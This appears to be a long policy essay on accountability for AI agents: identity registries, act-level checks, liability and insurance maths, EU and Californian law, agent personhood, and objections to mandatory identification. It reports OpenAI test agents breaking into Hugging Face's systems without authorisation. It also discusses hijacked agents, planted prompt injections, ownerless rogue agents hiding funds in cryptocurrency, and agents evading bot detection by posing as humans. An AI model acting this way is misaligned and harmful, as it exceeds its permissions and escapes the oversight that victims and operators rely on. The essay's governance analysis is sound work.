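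- **Rules.** Software compares an agent's decisions with machine-readable laws and other constraints.
- **Adjudication.** Automated systems handle disputes quickly and pass difficult ones to people.
- **Markets.** Audits, quality labels, competition policy and insurance put pressure on the companies that provide agents.
- **Portability.** An agent's identity, limits and past rulings follow it across platforms and countries.

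Chaffer and colleagues compare this to maritime law, which can hold a ship liable even when its owners are distant or unknown. Their proposal also addresses disputes about what a rule means, which Salfeld-Nebgen's fixed rules can't settle. In an early trial they describe, the online arbitration system Kleros offered a bounty for sneaking a picture that clearly showed a cat onto a list of dog pictures. One user succeeded with a white cat in the snow, but the jurors refused to pay the bounty because they thought the cat wasn't clear enough. People may have to decide what counts as "clearly", whereas software can easily check whether 94.2 is more than 80.

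The details need more work. To measure compliance, Chaffer and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's decisions with the permitted ones:

overlap = decisions in both sets ÷ decisions in either set.

They suggest a threshold of 1 where compliance must be total. But an agent that takes one of ten permitted actions and does nothing else has complied completely, and it scores 1/10. A better measure would be the share of the agent's own decisions that the rules permit, which is 1 in this example.

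The proposal as a whole is conceptual and deliberately leaves open who should run the registries and hold authority. It would also need many platforms and governments to cooperate. Salfeld-Nebgen's model offers less, but a company could try it on a single kind of act, such as software releases, where testing and review systems already exist.

### Mistakes, hijackings and dishonest principals

Checks on the agent and checks on the act tend to catch different failures:

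| | Checks on the agent | Checks on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken agent | Limit the damage, but usually miss the mistake | Catch missing or false facts that the rule covers |
| Hijacked agent | Can detect altered software and stop the agent after someone notices | Catch false evidence, but allow any act that satisfies the rule |
| Dishonest principal | Help to identify someone to pursue | Catch lies that a source can contradict, but not a bad purpose |

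The strongest reason to check an agent's actions is that agents make honest mistakes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. When a task required one action, between 37% and 67% of the agents' attempts came before they had established the necessary facts. Once they had the facts, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. On one set of cases, three combinations were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to assess a proposed action, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act themselves.

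Warnings may not be enough to fix this. In a smaller experiment with 43 tasks and three combinations, Lin and colleagues withheld a record the agents needed, and the agents still acted about half the time. Telling them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. A hub that lists the required facts and refuses to act without them would address this directly, whereas identifying the agent or attesting its software would not.

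Whether attestation stops a hijacked agent depends on what the attacker wants. A tax office that requires the land registry's signature on each price will reject false prices in the homeowner's appeal. But if the attacker wants the agent to buy overpriced shoes, every fact about the purchase may be true, and only a spending cap limits the loss.

Some systems combine the two kinds of check. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also checks at every action request whether someone has revoked the agent, so a revoked agent stops at its next request even if its credential hasn't expired. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a similar design, which checks both the proposed action and a "passport" containing the agent's identity and limits. An attacker who controls the machine could still corrupt records made there, so *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds hardware attestation.

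Checking facts is least effective against dishonest principals, because they can choose lies that no source can disprove. The land registry can show that the homeowner has sold her house, but not that she lied about a damp wall. If the office discovers the lie later, it needs to know who she is.

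## Accountability when an agent causes harm

Finding out who sent an agent doesn't guarantee compensation for the damage it does. The fifth premise of the case is that when an agent causes harm, someone able to pay will be held responsible. Suppose the homeowner's agent publishes the tenant's bank details by attaching the wrong file, a thief uses them to steal 5,000 euros, and the tenant wants the money back.

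### Four meanings of accountability

People use "accountability" for four different things, and the tenant needs all of them:

- **Tracing:** finding out whose agent filed the appeal
- **Explanation:** establishing what the agent did and why, such as whether it confused two files or followed an attacker's planted instruction
- **Liability:** a legal rule that obliges a particular person or company to compensate the tenant
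- **Ability to pay:** money or insurance that a court can reach

A registry might name the operator within minutes, but the tenant may still be unable to recover damages. The operator may have kept no logs. Even if logs show exactly what went wrong, a court may find that everyone took reasonable care. If the tenant does win in court, the company may be unable to pay.

Agent identifiers help mainly with tracing. They can also lead an investigator to the right logs, if someone kept them, but they don't change liability law or anyone's ability to pay. Still, gathering evidence, establishing liability and obtaining compensation usually depend on tracing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that firms have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that AI agents have no comparable system.

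### Who knew what in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model the system used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had been running on its models, which it was testing internally.

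Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. She cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of it in their systems over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If that is right, neither the victim nor the company responsible knew whose agents were involved when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity, but its announcement gives no date.

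Tracing succeeded because OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward, but the other three kinds of accountability did not follow automatically. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies' first accounts of the intrusion differed materially. In late July, OpenAI was still preparing a technical report, and two outside research groups were assessing how the models had behaved. Hugging Face's chief executive said Hugging Face strongly believed there was no malicious intent, but a company can be negligent without malice. There was little doubt only about OpenAI's ability to pay.

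Hadfield and colleagues use this incident to introduce their case for agent IDs. But an ID is useful only if a counterparty asks for it and the agent has a reason to show it. OpenAI had not authorised its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and an agent acting outside its authority need not show any credentials. Even if OpenAI had registered every test agent under the pseudonymous scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, Hugging Face would probably have had no identifier to look up. Criminals and agents with no human principal would have even less reason to carry one.

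IDs might have helped indirectly. If nearly all legitimate agents identified themselves, companies could investigate the rest sooner, but hardly any do so today. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that businesses that rent out AI chips could also demand identification. This would make it harder for an escaped agent to obtain more computing power, at least by legitimate means.

Better record-keeping by the operator would probably be more useful in cases like this. An operator that logs its test agents' outside connections and alerts staff to unexpected ones may notice an escape before the victim does. It can also search those logs as soon as a victim publishes the dates of an attack. Hadfield and colleagues separately propose *model deployment cards*, regular reports on how a company's models behave in use, including any attempts to escape. A quarterly report would be too slow for tracing an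 attack, but evidence of earlier escape attempts could help a court decide whether the developer should have anticipated the escape.

### What a responsible party can expect to pay

Liability also gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. How strong a reason depends on what they expect to pay if something goes wrong:

expected payment = chance of attribution × the smaller of harm and assets.

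The formula uses the smaller amount because a court can't collect more than the party has. Suppose an agent causes 10 million euros of harm and its operator has assets of 1 million. With a 50% chance of attribution, the operator expects to pay 0.5 million. An ID scheme that raises the chance to 90% raises the expected payment to 0.9 million. Even if attribution were certain, the operator could pay only 1 million, and 9 million of the harm would go uncompensated.

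| Chance of attribution | Assets or insurance | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 0.5 million | 5% |
| 90% | 1 million | 0.9 million | 9% |
| 50% | 10 million | 5 million | 50% |
| 90% | 10 million | 9 million | 90% |

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment-proof problem", in which a party that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. An operator should buy a safeguard that costs 2 million euros and would prevent 10 million euros of harm, but if it expects to pay only 0.5 or 0.9 million for that harm, it saves money by going without the safeguard.

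Courts could compensate for a low chance of attribution by awarding more than the harm. If an agent causes 10 million in harm and the chance of tracing it to the operator is 50%, an award of 20 million would raise the operator's expected payment to 10 million, provided the operator had the money. An operator with only 1 million would pay 1 million whether the award was 10 million or 20 million.

An ID scheme would make much more difference for everyday losses than for disasters. Most operators could pay the tenant's 5,000 euros, so raising the chance of attribution from 50% to 90% would raise the expected payment from 2,500 to 4,500 euros.

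The formula assumes that an identified party always loses in court. If victims can identify the operator 90% of the time but can prove what happened in only half of those cases, the operator with 1 million expects to pay 0.45 million. It would expect to pay more, 0.5 million, if victims could identify it only half the time but could always prove what happened. Better tracing could therefore achieve little if the logs are poor.

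Operators also risk losing future business, which can matter even to a company with few assets. Hadfield and Koh note that records of past behaviour can sustain cooperation because future trading partners can punish those with bad records. They also ask whether an agent should be blacklisted permanently for one violation, which may be accidental, and cite research in which erasing some records improves outcomes. But the threat of a bad reputation does not deter an operator that plans to close soon or can cheaply start again under a new name.

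### Insurance and bonds

One way to close the gap between harm and assets is to make operators carry insurance. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance each year of causing the 10 million euros of harm, with a 90% chance of attribution. An insurer that covers the full amount expects to pay

0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000,000 = 90,000 euros a year,

and has to charge at least that. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident, the insurer saves 45,000 euros a year and can offer the operator a discount. An uninsured operator with 1 million in assets expects to pay only 9,000 euros a year, so the same safeguard saves it just 4,500. Compulsory insurance can therefore make safeguards worth ten times as much to such an operator.

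An insurer can charge less to operators who run a safeguard only if it can tell whether the safeguard is running. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless operators the same price, and an insured operator may become less careful because someone else pays for accidents. Signed proof that the safeguard ran would help the insurer check.

Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent, and accidents involving agents may not be. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent, within and between firms, can make correlated mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a 1 million euro claim. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or 10 million euros. But if the operators all use one model and a flaw in it would affect them at the same time, the insurer might pay nothing in most years and 1 billion euros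 in about one year in a hundred. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves, and it may refuse to cover the risk or cap what it pays.

A *bond* is money that the operator deposits with a third party in advance, to pay any damages a court awards. The money remains available if the operator goes bankrupt or disappears, and victims could receive it without learning the operator's name. But if the money could have earned 5% elsewhere, a bond of 10 million euros costs the operator 500,000 euros a year, more than five times the 90,000 euros of expected insurance claims. Large companies could afford this but most start-ups couldn't, so bonds make more sense for small, frequent losses, such as mistaken purchases.

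### Developers, operators and principals

Lawmakers can also let victims claim from a richer party further up the chain. Three parties are usually involved:

| Party | What it controls | Why liability may be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and testing | It doesn't see or control most uses |
| Operator | Tools, permissions, logs and monitoring | It may have few assets and be unable to inspect the model |
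| Principal | The task and its limits | She may be an ordinary person who can't judge the risks |

Under the usual rules for human agents, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The homeowner authorised an appeal, and a court might well treat attaching the wrong file as part of filing it. Hadfield and Koh point out that people increasingly give agents much more general instructions; their example is "go make $1 million". It is hard to say which acts such an instruction authorises, and unclear how well users will be able to control their agents.

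If the tenant can claim from either the operator or the developer, the operator's lack of money matters less. The two companies can agree how to share the cost. The developer might then refuse to supply operators that have no insurance or keep no logs, which would put pressure on operators that a court might never reach.

Lawmakers also have to decide how much the victim needs to prove. Under *negligence*, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

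A negligence rule spares companies from paying for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and it can still encourage worthwhile precautions. In the insurance example, the expected harm is 1% of 10 million euros, or 100,000 a year, so a safeguard that halves it is worth 50,000 a year. A court could find an operator negligent for omitting the safeguard if it costs 30,000 a year, but not if it costs 80,000.

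An operator that expects to pay for all the harm it causes would make the same choices under strict liability, but the court wouldn't need to work out which safeguards were reasonable. That is a considerable advantage when experts disagree about how to control agents and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Strict liability also covers the harm that remains after an operator has taken care. With the 30,000-euro safeguard in place, an operator still causes an expected 50,000 euros of harm a year. If the operator grows a thousandfold and the risk grows in proportion, the expected harm rises to 50 million euros a year. Under negligence, the operator pays for none of this harm, so it has little reason to consider it when deciding how many agents to run.

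The main difficulty with strict liability is that agents do things nobody predicted. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal regimes hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or avoid. Even strict product liability has exceptions, such as when consumers behave in unforeseeable ways. One reply is that a developer can expect some mistakes and set its prices accordingly without foreseeing any particular one. Similarly, employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful.

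That reply is convincing for commercial operators and developers, which can spread the cost across many customers. It is much weaker for the homeowner, who can't spread the cost and knows little about the software, and for volunteers who give software away. It therefore seems reasonable to hold companies that sell or run agents strictly liable, and to hold the people who use them liable only for negligence.

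### What current law provides

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes fairly close to strict liability. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. There is no need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Its provisions bear on all four kinds of accountability:

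- **Tracing.** If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor. A distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable itself. Distributors therefore have a reason to keep records even if the product carries no identifier.
- **Explanation.** Courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it must hand over. They can also presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that her claim is likely to be true. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.
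- **Liability.** A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defect in an agent allows a prompt injection to succeed, the manufacturer can't pay less by pointing to the attacker.
- **Ability to pay.** When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If they are all insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, but don't have to.

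However, only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. It also covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Publishing the tenant's bank details doesn't destroy or corrupt them, and the stolen money may not count as damaged property, so the tenant would probably have to rely on other law, such as data protection rules.

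A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Since nobody can reliably predict a language model's behaviour from its weights, developers may often try this defence. The courts' response to it will largely determine how strict the rules are for agents.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The section comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

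The change doesn't introduce strict liability. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of the bill, existing law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the bill leaves that standard in place. The change may be hard to apply, because courts will have to distinguish the defense it forbids from a similar one it allows. An operator can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted alone, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

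Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a similar position on autonomy. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports its statement of 8 October. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, including cases where agents reached outside systems such as Hugging Face's. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these are only enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach.

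The ICO also invited evidence until 20 November on topics including agent security, logging and who counts as the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The evidence will inform a statutory code. If an agent published a British tenant's bank details, the tenant would need to know whether the controller was the operator, the homeowner or the tax office, because data protection law places most duties on the controller.

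### Suing the agent itself

All these rules depend on finding a person or company behind the agent. An alternative is to make the agent, or a company that agents run, a *legal person* that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The A-corp is one version of this. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed legal personhood in this form, and that the Argentine Congress was considering the bill in late August 2026. Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

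Supporters argue that agents may eventually be able to run businesses, and that other firms will hesitate to deal with those businesses if they can't sue them for breach of contract. The law could also require an agent-run company to pay taxes and act in its principals' interests. But a right to sue is worth little if the company has no money, so, as Hadfield and Koh point out, agents would need assets in their own name that a court could seize.

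In a January 2026 report, the ICO wrote that agents are not legal entities and should not be considered as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Hadfield and colleagues raise a related concern, that people could escape liability by shifting it to an agent. Suppose a company with assets of 100 million euros runs an agent that causes 10 million euros of harm. If the victims can trace and prove this, the company pays all 10 million. If it had first put the agent in an A-corp with 1 million euros, the victims would get only 1 million, even with perfect identification.

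Defenders of A-corps can correctly reply that companies already limit their liability by putting risky work into subsidiaries. But this also means that an agent-run business can already operate as an ordinary company, which customers can sue. Hadfield and colleagues themselves note that existing tort, property and company law can provide accountability without giving agents rights. Agents may also make it much cheaper to set up and run large numbers of companies with few assets.

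A stronger reply is that the law could require every A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance, and let courts pursue owners who deliberately underfund it. Insurance of 10 million euros would fully compensate the victims in the example. But lawmakers could impose the same requirement on human-run operators without creating a new kind of legal person. The argument specific to the A-corp is that penalizing the company would deter the agents running it, which depends on whether those agents act to protect the company's future.

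Legal personhood would let a court name an agent as the defendant when the agent has no owner, but the court might still be unable to collect damages. Hadfield and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems without a human principal will run themselves on poorly monitored computers. Such an agent would have no reason to register or to keep its money where a court could seize it. Cryptocurrency would be an obvious choice, because accounts need no identification and nobody can reverse a payment.

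Hadfield and colleagues suggest making it harder for ownerless agents to acquire money. Banks could freeze accounts linked to rogue agents, and developers could train models to refuse cryptocurrency dealings without explicit human instruction. They warn that overly strict limits could drive agents towards less regulated payment systems. Victims of harm that an ownerless agent has already done may have to rely on a compensation fund. The EU directive allows member states to set one up for cases where nobody is liable for a defective product, preferably without using taxpayers' money. Developers could pay into such a fund according to how widely people use their models, although careful developers would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

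## Objections to requiring agents to identify themselves

A victim can trace an agent through its identifier only if the agent showed one. A *declared agent* tells the counterparty that it is software and shows evidence of who sent it. A law could require every agent to declare itself, or individual websites could refuse those that don't. Critics object that such a requirement would be easy to evade, help large companies shut out rivals, expose the people who use agents, and give registries too much power.

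### How many agents declare themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented the practices of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025:

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and internet addresses for websites to check | 7 |
| Imitate an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
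| Sign their web requests | 1 |

A *user-agent string* is a line of text that identifies a browser or bot, and any program can copy it. In the survey, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The survey used public documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more than their developers have documented.

More companies have since started signing agent requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google signs some of its agent's requests and calls the practice experimental. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that businesses use to run agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, so a website can recognise the service but not the business that sent the agent. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for its customers.

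Arkose's data suggest that signing is still rare, but a few companies could change this quickly. Meta's Muse sends most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security sees (Southern, 2026). If Meta signed all of Muse's requests, most agent requests to the sites HUMAN protects would carry a signature.

Operators have little reason to identify their agents when most websites let agents in without identification. The security firm DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits from alarming results.

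### What a signed request covers

A request signed under Web Bot Auth has three extra fields, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address where the website can find the operator's public key. The signature must cover at least the domain the agent is contacting, such as the tax office's. It can also cover the particular page, but it covers the contents of a form only if the agent adds a fingerprint of them.

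If the homeowner's operator signed only the domain when submitting her appeal, someone who obtained the signed fields from a leaked log could attach them to a different form for the same office until the signature expired. The draft standard recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. For anything more serious than reading a page, the office should require the signature to cover the form.

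The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but websites will keep accepting the key until they next fetch the list. Replacing a key is otherwise easy. Websites identify the operator by the address of its list, so the operator keeps its reputation when it changes keys.

### Agents that pass for people

The argument from evasion has two premises and a conclusion:

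1. An agent working inside its principal's browser can look just like the principal.
2. Criminals can run open models on their own computers or buy resold access to commercial ones, and they have no reason to identify themselves.
3. An identification requirement therefore mostly binds honest people.

The first premise is largely true. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains that an agent in a customer's browser or app may send a service the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer would. Software that looks for unusual behaviour can sometimes detect automation but can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised it.

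Lawful businesses also evade detection. Staufer and colleagues note that the company Browser Use advertises its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and to browse "like a human". As long as websites block agents that identify themselves, even an honest operator has a reason not to identify its agent.

Defenders of identification can reply that licence plates also mainly bind honest drivers. They are useful anyway, partly because a car without plates stands out. Whether an undeclared agent stands out depends on how well a website can detect software. Suppose a website receives 10,000 visits, of which 9,000 are from people, 900 from honest agents and 100 from malicious agents. The malicious agents never declare themselves. Their share of the undeclared visits under suspicion would be:

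| | Website can't tell agents from people | Website can |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of honest agents declare themselves | 100 of 9,982, or 1.0% | 100 of 982, or 10% |
| All honest agents declare themselves | 100 of 9,100, or 1.1% | 100 of 100 |

If every honest agent identifies itself, a website that can detect software can spot every malicious agent, because only those remain unidentified. If the website can't detect software, full adoption gives it almost no information, because the malicious agents are still hidden among 9,000 people. Signatures stop attackers from posing as a popular agent, but attackers can pose as ordinary visitors instead.

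Loosemore has a better reply, which is that services should stop relying on detection and instead check evidence about an agent when the agent offers it. They should also limit any act with serious consequences, whoever seems to be performing it. His examples are a spending cap, a new confirmation request sent to the person, a receipt, and a way to undo the act. He says services should treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

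The tax office could apply this to requests to change the bank account where it sends refunds. It could ask the homeowner to confirm through a separate channel, wait a week before using the new details, and send a receipt to her old address. These precautions work equally well against a hijacked agent, a thief with her password, and her own careless click.

These safeguards have weaknesses. If the agent controls a user's phone as well as her browser, it may be able to press the confirmation button itself, so the office would need something the agent can't supply, such as her fingerprint. Frequent confirmations would also lead to the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed. And some harms, such as publishing a tenant's bank details, can't easily be undone.

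These measures also would not reduce a flood of valid requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. He acknowledges that his approach will not deal with all such pressure.

The evasion objection therefore defeats any scheme that depends on dangerous agents identifying themselves. Identification can still be useful because honest principals may want an agent that a service can recognise, and the service can offer them something in return. One diagram in Loosemore's briefing includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but a service can enforce that only at an entrance built for agents. If that entrance is slower or more demanding than the ordinary website, agents will use the website instead. The tax office would do better to make the agents' entrance more convenient, for example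 by accepting structured data and reporting errors immediately.

### Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity out

The second objection concerns competition:

1. A website that can identify an agent can also block it.
2. Some large websites offer agents of their own, or earn money from advertising that other companies' agents ignore.
3. These websites will therefore use identification to exclude agents that are good for users but bad for the websites' profits.

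The main test of this in court has been *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon refused permission before Comet's release. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

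Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had continued to access Amazon's systems without authorisation after a warning letter, and had sent private user data to its own servers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

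On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. It reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and that the person accessing Amazon was the user. In the court's view, Comet's assistant was only a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court limited its ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website from its operator's servers. The court also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service, which a company can do through a contract claim instead of an anti-hacking law.

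Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The dispute has since returned to the lower court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so new facts could change the outcome. By 21 September Amazon had also blocked Muse from its store.

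The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla, EleutherAI and others. The brief notes that Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon and doesn't compare prices elsewhere. It cites an estimate that airlines' resistance to fare-comparison services cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year. The group was arguing for one side, but its point about incentives is hard to dispute.

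It also gives an example where identification would defeat the purpose of a visit. Researchers used automated browsers to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. If the inquiries had been labeled as automated research, the hosts might have discriminated less. Journalists who check whether a shop shows different prices to different customers face the same problem. Any identification requirement would need an exception for such tests, and a company under investigation shouldn't have the power to grant it.

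However, websites have legitimate reasons to keep some agents out. An agent may send private data to its operator, and malicious agents may attack the site or other customers. Staufer and colleagues observe that browser agents work on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. A shop that can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one may reasonably block both. Identification could let a willing shop admit the careful one.

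### When an infrastructure company keeps the list

Many websites leave decisions about bots to the company that carries their traffic, so a few such companies could control access to a large part of the web. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and now checks signatures across its network. A bot operator has to register its list of keys with Cloudflare before its traffic counts as verified. On the same day in July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for verified bots and opened a trial that let websites charge crawlers for access, which, as Rijo points out, requires identifying the crawler.

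Cloudflare and Perplexity have already clashed over who must follow a website's rules. Staufer and colleagues report that Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers that used generic signatures to get around blocks. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and needn't obey the file listing what crawlers should avoid. The dispute is partly about honesty and partly about what counts as a crawler. An infrastructure company that settles these questions for its customers is making policy, even if each customer can change the settings.

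The protocol doesn't require a single gatekeeper. Any website can fetch an operator's keys and check a signature without Cloudflare's help. IETF's draft specification *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would also provide a common format for lists of signing agents, so that several organisations could publish them and websites could switch between them more easily. Many small websites will probably still use whichever list their provider recommends, and competition between lists won't help an agent that every major list rejects.

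### The AI AGENT Act

Virginia senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would separate the power to identify agents from the power to exclude them. It would require large platforms to admit registered agents and require those agents to act in their users' interests. His office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026) warns that, without clear rules, dominant platforms could disadvantage competing agents or steer users towards their own products.

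Warner published the draft on 29 June 2026 and formally introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes it as pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its main provisions are:

- **Access.** Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them on the same terms as a user. Platforms couldn't favour their own agents and would have to provide functionally equivalent access to others.
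- **Registration.** Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that break the rules. Independent bodies could certify a provider, which would create a presumption that it complies.
- **Loyalty.** Providers would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, protect users' data and keep records that others can audit. They couldn't use the data for advertising, and users couldn't waive these protections.
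- **Review.** A platform that denied an agent access would have to report this to the FTC, and the denial would be subject to administrative review.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the June draft covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers. That threshold makes sense because if a small shop turns a user away, they can usually go elsewhere.

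The bill would answer much of the gatekeeping objection, because a platform could ask who an agent is but couldn't reject it merely for being a competitor. Platforms could still obstruct agents in less obvious ways, such as by omitting discounts from the interface agents use or making it respond slowly, and the FTC would have to decide whether that counts as equivalent access. Platforms could also use security as a pretext, although the risks are real. The bill was introduced on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that mandatory access might give attackers more ways in.

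The bill also leaves out the arrangement at issue in Amazon's lawsuit, in which an agent controls the user's browser and appears to the website as the user. It assumes that agents will access websites through a separate channel. It doesn't settle who pays when a registered agent exceeds its instructions either. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive one than she expected, the user, the hotel and the agent's provider could all dispute the charge.

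The gatekeeping objection is strong when a company checks the identity of agents that compete with its own. A right of access seems the best answer, but in the United States it is only a proposal. Until it becomes law, Amazon can decide whether to admit an agent that its operator has declared.

### What an agent's records reveal

The privacy objection would remain even if every platform treated agents fairly:

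1. Instructions to an agent can reveal a person's aims and circumstances, as well as the pages she visited.
2. To hold anyone responsible later, somebody has to keep a link between the agent's acts and that person.
3. Anyone who can combine those records can learn a great deal about her life.
4. Safeguards against combining them may fail, and people who fear this may avoid asking for legitimate help.

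Flanagan contrasts a record that someone visited several airline websites with a record of what that person told their agent. They might have asked it to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information. Flanagan also mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, so knowing that a visitor uses an agent could sometimes suggest something about their health.

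Some accountability measures would add to these records. The June draft of Warner's bill would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, according to CyberScoop. The introduced version provides for auditable records kept in real time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary. The ban on using the data for advertising would reduce the commercial risk, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from stealing the data or an employee from looking up an ex-partner.

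Much of this information already exists, which partly answers the objection. A company that runs an agent on its own servers generally has to process the user's instructions, whether or not there is a registry. The tax office also has to know whose valuation it is reconsidering. Identification adds relatively little risk in these cases, but it adds much more when an agent asks a clinic about a treatment or compares prices in a shop, which a person could often do without giving a name.

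### What pseudonyms and escrow protect

The usual technical answer is to give each service a different pseudonym and let a neutral third party hold the link to the principal's name. These measures protect against some people much better than others:

| Who might identify the principal | Different pseudonym for each service | Name held in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Two shops comparing records | Stops them from matching identifiers, but not names, addresses or payment cards | Adds little |
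| An airline reading a detailed request | Doesn't hide what the request reveals | Adds little |
| The registry | Doesn't help if the registry can connect the pseudonyms | Helps if a separate organisation holds the name |
| A hacker who breaks into the registry | May still expose patterns of activity | Hides the name unless the hacker also breaks into the escrow holder |
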